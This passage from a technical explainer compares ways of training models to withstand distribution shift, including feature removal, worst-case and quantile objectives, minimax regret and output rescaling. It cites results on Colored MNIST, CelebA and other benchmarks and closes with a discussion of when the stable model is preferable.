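The worst-case rule is for cases where nobody can defend a value of $p$, but the engineer can often defend a range. If $p$ lies between 5% and 20%, training for 20% keeps the expected loss at or below 0.500, and no other predictor can guarantee a lower loss over that range. The engineer has to give up colour entirely only if they can't rule out a $p$ of 46.7% or more.

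### Removing a feature hurts some groups

Colour is useful on Colored MNIST because the labels are noisy. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that a shortage of data can cause accuracy to fall when a spurious feature is removed, even if the remaining features determine the label exactly.

Their smallest example has a target $y=2z_1+2z_2$, a spurious feature $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$, and a single training example with $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Among the linear rules that fit this example, training picks the one with the smallest weights:

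- Without $s$, the rule is $2z_1$. It gives $z_2$ a weight of 0, although the true weight is 2.
- With $s$, the rule is $z_1+s$, which equals $2z_1+\alpha z_2$. The spurious feature has supplied a guess of $\alpha$ for the weight on $z_2$.

Removing $s$ therefore raises the error whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. In a version with a third core feature, also with a true weight of 2, the spurious feature supplies a correct guess of 2 for $z_2$ and a bad guess of $-2$ for $z_3$. Removing it harms people who differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps people who differ mainly in $z_3$. If the two are uncorrelated, overall error rises when the variance of $z_2$ is more than three times that of $z_3$. (The condition printed in the paper attaches the 3 to the wrong variance.)

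Khani and Liang prove that even with balanced data, where the spurious feature and the target are independent in training and at test time, removing the feature can help or harm, depending on the other features. Removal can also increase reliance on a second spurious feature. In one of their examples, the weight on the second feature rises from $2/3$ to 1.

One experiment tested neural networks on CelebA, with 1,000 labelled photographs. The task was to recognise lipstick, and the full model also received the presence of earrings as an input.

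| Group | Share of people | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

On Wikipedia comments, hiding identity terms from a toxicity classifier lowered average accuracy only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but accuracy rose by 26 points in one group and fell by 11 in another. For comments containing the word "gay", it rose by 19 points on harmless comments and fell by 40 on toxic ones.

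Unlabelled data can recover much of the lost average accuracy. In robust self-training, the full model labels a large unlabelled set, and a second model without the spurious input then trains on both this set and the original labelled set. This recovered 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on CelebA, 0.6 of the 1.1 lost on the comments, and all of the 0.6 lost on pairs of handwritten digits. On the digits, the gap between the two models also shrank as the labelled set grew. Neither unlabelled data nor more labelled data would work on Colored MNIST, because the flipped labels cannot be identified from shape.

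### Measured gains on hard cases

Duchi and Namkoong measured the other side of the exchange. They trained a digit classifier on handwritten images, replaced a small share of these with typewritten ones, and did not tell the classifier which were which. Worst-case training used a $\chi^2$ ball of radius 50. The table gives errors on new typewritten digits:

| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, worst-case | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, worst-case |
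|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

Worst-case training raised accuracy on the typewritten 9 by five points and lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points. The smaller loss still matters because handwritten images are far more common. With 1% typewritten data in training, accuracy over all typewritten digits rose by 0.83 points. If handwritten accuracy falls by 0.1 points, average accuracy improves only when typewritten digits make up more than about 11% of the images in use. If it falls by 0.2 points, the threshold is about 19%. Worst-case training also made some results worse when the training data had no typewritten digits, raising the error on the digit 6 from 35.63% to 38.39%.

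A second task was to predict violent crime rates from 122 attributes of a community. Over 50 random splits of the data, the worst-case model's median error was similar to or slightly above that of ordinary regularised models, but its largest errors were much smaller. Widening the ball slowly raised the median error and lowered the maximum.

On Duchi and Namkoong's third task, naming dog breeds, worst-case training improved accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17% and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the model's five best guesses. They suspect that the worst-case objective acted as a regulariser. If so, part of the gain reflects a weak baseline, and comparison with a better-regularised ERM model might have shown the usual trade-off between average and worst-case accuracy.

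### Minimax regret

Minimax regret subtracts from each environment's loss the lowest loss attainable there, which keeps a noisy environment from dominating. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a small example to show how far minimax regret and DRO can differ. An outcome is 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, $\mu$ can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the model must predict one number $f$ under squared loss. The expected loss is $f^2-2\mu f+\mu$ and the regret is $(f-\mu)^2$. DRO chooses $f=0.5$, the best answer for the noisiest case, $\mu=0.5$, but this choice has a regret of $1/4$ if $\mu$ is 1. Minimax regret chooses $f=0.75$, and its regret never exceeds $1/16$.

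The opposite preference can also be reasonable. Agarwal and Zhang give an example that amounts to the following, with the lowest loss in each environment set by one of the three models:

| Model | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model B, whose loss is 0.01 lower than model C's in environment 1 but 0.5 higher in environment 2. DRO selects model C, which most people would prefer. Minimax regret chooses B because it compares both models with model A's perfect score in environment 1, which neither comes near. In practice, such a score may come from overfitting. The lowest attainable loss is hardest to estimate for small groups, where a network can memorise every example.

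### Risk at a chosen quantile of environments

Another compromise is to accept a bad result in a few environments. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat environments as random draws from one distribution and minimise the loss that a model stays within with probability $\alpha$:

$$\min_f\ \min\big\{t:\ \Pr_e[R^e(f)\le t]\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

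With $\alpha=0.5$ this is the loss in the median environment, and with $\alpha=1$ it is the worst-case loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the objective and defends it by arguing that no model can generalise to arbitrary environments.

In practice, Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution of losses from the training environments and smooth it, so that its tail extends beyond the highest loss observed. They tested the method on photographs of animals from camera traps, with 243 cameras in training and 48 new ones at test time:

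| Method | Mean loss | Loss at the 90th percentile of cameras | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile objective, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile objective, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile objective, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than ERM in all three columns, while the quantile objective improved both the mean and the tail. Eastwood and colleagues caution that the 48 test cameras may not be typical of the training cameras. On a dataset of molecules, they found that the quantile objective with $\alpha=0.99$ had a slightly higher mean loss than ERM (0.053 against 0.051) but reduced the highest loss from 16.04 to 7.16. Each environment contained only 3.6 molecules on average, so the highest loss may reflect a single odd molecule.

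The objective also did well on Colored MNIST. Starting from a network trained by ERM, it reached 71.4% accuracy under reversal, compared with 27.9% for ERM, 29.0% for group DRO and 71.6% for V-REx. The probabilistic guarantee cannot explain this, because one cannot estimate from two environments how often a reversal occurs. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the smoothed tail penalises any difference between the training losses, much as V-REx does.

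A quantile takes no account of how bad the excluded environments are. At $\alpha=0.9$, a reversal with a 5% chance has no effect on training, so the model follows colour. One with a 15% chance counts in full, and the model ignores colour. Conditional value at risk avoids this jump by averaging over the worst share $\kappa$ of environments:

$$\min_f\ \min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[(R^e(f)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

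Duchi and Namkoong apply the same formula to individual examples. The formula gives the average loss at $\kappa=1$ and approaches the worst case as $\kappa$ shrinks. With $\kappa=0.1$ and a 5% chance of reversal, half of the worst tenth of environments are reversed, so the solution ignores colour.

### Mixing average and worst-case loss

The simplest intermediate objective adds the two losses with a weight $t$ between 0 and 1:

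$$\min_\theta\ (1-t)\,R_{\text{avg}}(\theta)+t\,\max_g R_g(\theta).$$

On Colored MNIST with groups defined by label and colour, the solution is the predictor fitted at an agreement rate of $0.85(1-t)$, until that rate reaches 0.5. It follows shape once $t$ exceeds 0.12 and ignores colour entirely from $t=0.41$. Below $t=0.41$, choosing $t$ is equivalent to assuming a reversal probability of about $1.13t$, so an engineer who picks $t=0.2$ because it seems moderate is assuming a 23% chance of reversal.

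Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, describe a method of this kind, SharpDRO, which other researchers developed for corrupted images. Each training step adds two gradients:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big(\hat G+\sum_s p_s\tilde G_s\Big).$$

Here $\hat G$ is the gradient of the average loss, and $\tilde G_s$ is the gradient for corruption level $s$, computed at slightly shifted parameters. The weights $p_s$ grow with each level's loss, as in group DRO. If the shift is zero and all the weight ends up on the worst level, this is the mixed objective with $t=0.5$.

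The original tests of SharpDRO used only large networks and data in which badly corrupted images were rare. Holland and Hamada report that its performance drops dramatically with simpler models. Simpler models can't fit every example, so more of the data counts as difficult, and emphasising difficult examples competes with learning the rest. They propose a criterion that penalises widely spread losses, needs no corruption labels and takes half as many gradient computations as SharpDRO.

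### Rescaling outputs after training

An engineer can also move between average and worst-group accuracy without retraining. Seo and Han multiply the score $\hat y_c$ of each class by a factor $s_c$ and predict the class with the largest product:

$$\arg\max_c\ s_c\,\hat y_c.$$

On CelebA, ERM gives blond men too low a score for "blond". If the factor for that class is 3 and the other is 1, a photograph counts as blond whenever its score exceeds 0.25 instead of 0.5. A variant sorts images into 20 clusters by their features and chooses separate factors for each cluster. Both versions choose the factors on validation data with group labels. Worst-group accuracies were:

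| Dataset | ERM | ERM, one set of factors | ERM, factors by cluster | Group DRO | Group DRO, factors by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3% | 81.6% | 89.3% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| CivilComments | 54.5% | 65.5% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 69.6% |
| Satellite images | 34.5% | 35.7% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 36.4% |

On CelebA, rescaling removes most of the gap between ERM and group DRO, so much of that gap came from where the ERM model placed the boundary between classes. Seo and Han chose separate factors to maximise average accuracy, so their reported averages do not show how much average accuracy is lost when the factors are chosen for worst-group accuracy. They summarise this trade-off as the area under the curve of the best worst-group accuracy attainable at each level of average accuracy. With one set of factors, the area on CelebA was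 83.0 for ERM, 77.3 for JTT and 87.3 for group DRO. JTT's advantage over plain ERM on this dataset thus disappears once both are rescaled, while group DRO keeps its lead.

A single set of factors works on CelebA because the correlation mainly suppresses one class. On Colored MNIST, colour is equally misleading in both classes, so raising one class's score harms the other, and no choice of factors lifts the ideal ERM predictor's worst-group accuracy above zero. Using separate factors for each cluster could work there if the clusters separate red images from green ones. A similar effect probably explains why factors by cluster bring a larger gain on Waterbirds. However, factors by cluster need more labels. With 1% of the CelebA validation set, which would contain about two blond men, worst-group accuracy averaged 60.4% with factors by cluster and 79.2% with a single set.

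### When to prefer the stable model

One argument for the more accurate model is that its advantage is certain and present every day, whereas the reversal may never happen. Operators of many systems can also correct the problem if it does. If a model runs for a year and they can detect a reversal and replace the model within two weeks, it spends at most 4% of the year in the reversed environment. On the Colored MNIST figures, that is well below the break-even point of 13.3%, so the colour rule is the better choice. Ignoring a feature also doesn't automatically make a model fair or safe. In Khani and Liang's test on CelebA, two groups that together made up 68% of people lost accuracy.

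Detection requires correct labels, though, and these may arrive months later or not at all. A medical model that recommends no treatment may never reveal that treatment would have helped. Errors after a reversal also come all at once and fall on the same kind of case, which can make each of them more harmful than a scattered error. If each extra error under reversal does five times as much harm, the break-even probability falls from 13.3% to

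$$\frac{10}{10+5\times65}\approx3\%.$$

The disagreement is partly about ethics. Holland and Hamada connect the worst-case objective with the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how the worst-off fare, and an equal average over groups with the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined an impartial observer. On an equal average, a small loss for several groups can outweigh a large gain for one, which the Rawlsian view doesn't allow. Someone who holds that view may therefore accept the stable model even without expecting a reversal, because the conflicting groups already get worse predictions in the training environment.

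Rawls's principle concerns people, however, and many environments differ only in camera, font or year. For these, the case for stability depends on how likely a reversal is, how much harm it would do and how long it would take to notice. If the operators can estimate these, they can use them to set the mixture or the weight $t$. Otherwise, the stable model at least has an accuracy they know in advance, provided the feature it relies on really is stable.
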